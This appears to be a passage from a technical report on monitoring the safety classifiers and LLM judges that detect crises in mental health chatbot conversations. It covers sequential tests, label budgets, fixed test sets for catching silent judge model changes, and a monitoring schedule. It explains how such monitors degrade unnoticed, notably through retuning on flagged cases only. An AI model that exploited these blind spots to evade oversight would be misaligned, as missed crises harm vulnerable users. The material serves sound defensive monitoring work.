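Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use the classifier's internal representations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) to estimate the probability that each verdict contradicts the company's policy. In the best case, this caught 81% of the unsafe content that the original classifier had missed. The same estimates can serve as an alarm, because an unfamiliar phrase may change these numbers even if the final score is low. But the estimates have to be updated as traffic changes, which requires more labels.

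### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

With fresh labels, a company can test recall directly, but repeated testing often produces false alarms. If the company runs an ordinary test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Li found that the common practice of repeating such a test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

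Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this with limits that hold at every moment at once. Applied to the miss rate, their method works as follows:

1. The developer uses labelled crises from before release to compute an upper limit on the original miss rate.
2. Whenever experts confirm new crises, a program computes a lower limit on the current miss rate.
3. It raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

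The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value, however often somebody checks. A change counts as harmless if it raises the miss rate by no more than a set tolerance. In a test on distorted images of digits, only one kind of distortion consistently set off the alarm, because the others barely reduced accuracy.

This kind of test needs labels, though they may arrive late, and labels for unflagged conversations come only from audits. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to the test so that it needs fewer labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks estimated errors instead of confirmed ones, so its alarm is only as reliable as the estimates.

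Labels also limit how small a decline a company can notice. To compare recall in two periods, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of crises needed in each period is roughly

*n = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²*

| Recall falls from 90% to | Crises per period | Random conversations at 1% prevalence | Random conversations at 0.15% prevalence |
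|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 683 | 68,300 | 455,000 |
| 80% | 196 | 19,600 | 131,000 |
| 70% | 59 | 5,900 | 39,000 |
| 50% | 17 | 1,700 | 11,000 |

If a very large earlier audit established the original recall, about 85 new crises are enough to detect a fall to 80%. Continuous checking needs somewhat more crises because its limits are wider.

A mental health chatbot might have 100,000 conversations a week, 1% of them crises. Experts who read 2,000 random conversations a week will find about 20 crises, so they need about ten weeks to notice that the share the classifier catches has fallen from 90% to 80%. By then it will have missed about 1,000 more people than it would have at 90%. They would notice a fall to 50% within about a week. Monitoring can limit the harm from a large decline, but a modest one will affect many people before anyone can be confident that it is real.

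### Fixed test conversations

A change in the model behind an LLM judge is much easier to detect. The developer repeatedly runs the judge on a fixed set of conversations that people have labelled. Because the set is fixed, any change in the results beyond random variation must come from a change in the judge.

Li tested this with judges that rate chatbot answers and summaries. He used 200 labelled items and had the judge rescore one of them for every five new items. His test keeps a running total that starts at 1, rises when a result points to a change and falls when it doesn't. If nothing has changed, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so people can check it as often as they like. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on the answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 labelled items, rescored a quarter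 as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

The average score isn't enough, though. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three models as judges of research proposals, and found no consistent tendency towards strictness or leniency. The new Mistral model was a little more lenient on average, yet 59% of the proposals it ranked in the top 30% were different. Developers should therefore compare verdicts one by one. *RADE* (2026) recommends a simple measure:

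*change between versions = share of test requests with a different outcome*

A model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same conversation even when the model hasn't changed. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model judge whether a chatbot's replies followed rules that two clinicians had finalised. Across three runs, the verdict changed in 30 of 294 conversations (10.2%) when the model's output included some randomness, and in none when the randomness was switched off.

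If the 10.2% means that the three runs didn't all agree, any two runs would differ on about 7% to 10% of conversations, so 14 to 20 changed verdicts would be normal on 200 fixed conversations. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If the new version misses 12 crises that the old one caught and catches 3 that the old one missed, chance would produce a split this uneven about 4% of the time.

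Lyu and colleagues also built an alternative to the judge, in which the model answers factual questions about a conversation and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. Revising the rules and rewording the questions changed 126 of 500 outcomes and raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%. Applying the new rules to the old answers changed only one outcome, so most of the change came from the rewording. On a separate set of labelled messages, the revised system was much better at recognising harmless messages, but it recognised only 15 of the 18 crisis messages, down from 17. Even a small edit is therefore a reason to rerun the full test and report recall separately.

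In the May 2026 post that introduced safety summaries, OpenAI reports testing its updates on several models to help ensure that the updates remain effective as models change. The post also mentions monitoring systems but gives no recall figure for live conversations.

A fixed set of test conversations becomes less useful over time. If developers keep adding lines to the prompt for crises in the set that the classifier misses, the set becomes a tuning set. The conversations also become dated because they contain no new slang, and Li notes that they need replacing when people's standards change. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. A company could let developers see the permanent set and keep the fresh one hidden from them.

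### Retuning on flagged cases

Retuning on recent conversations, the natural response to an alarm, can make the classifier worse if experts have read only the flagged ones. In the example of the new phrase, they would label the 108 crises that the classifier caught and none of the 42 it missed. If the developer then raises the threshold to reduce false positives, while still catching 95% of the labelled crises, true recall falls from 0.72 to 0.68.

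The next batch of labels comes from the stricter classifier, so that batch also lacks the crises the classifier has just stopped catching. If the developer repeats the procedure, true recall falls to 56% after five rounds, while measured recall is 95% in every round. The reviewers' workload also shrinks each round, which looks like progress.

A classifier's prompt can get worse in the same way when a language model rewrites it to prevent false alarms, because nobody labels the crises that the classifier stops flagging.

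Xin and colleagues retrained their classifier mainly on its likely misses. Of the new training examples, 35% were toxic comments that the classifier had scored low, and 25% were chosen to cover attacks on particular groups that it was likely to miss. Another 25% were harmless comments that it had scored high, included to prevent excessive flagging, and the remaining 15% were uncertain cases. Recall rose from 0.845 to 0.878 on later comments from the same source, and from 0.711 to 0.852 on a different collection of hate speech. A company can copy this only if its audits find enough confirmed misses.

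### A monitoring schedule

The intervals below would suit a service with about 100,000 conversations a week. A smaller one would need longer periods to collect enough crises.

| Signal or occasion | Check that should follow |
|---|---|
| Every day: flag rate and scores, separately by topic, language and depth | If they change, rerun the fixed conversations first. If those results are stable, experts read the conversations least like the old ones, flagged or not. |
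| Every week, and after any change to the model, prompt or threshold | Run the fixed conversations several times and compare verdicts one by one. If newly missed crises clearly outnumber newly caught ones, return to the old version where possible. |
| A second classifier disagrees with the first more often than usual | Experts read a sample of the disagreements and look for new expressions. |
| Every week: a random audit sample that includes unflagged conversations | Update a sequential test of the miss rate. If it raises an alarm, compare the tuned and untuned versions on old and new crises. |
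| A user, relative or court case reveals a missed crisis | Search for similar conversations, and add the case to the fixed set that developers can see. |
| The company changes its definition of danger | Relabel the fixed conversations and measure recall again before comparing it with earlier figures. |
| Before any retuning | Add confirmed misses from the audits to the flagged cases, then test the result on the sealed set. Any earlier statistical certificate no longer applies. |
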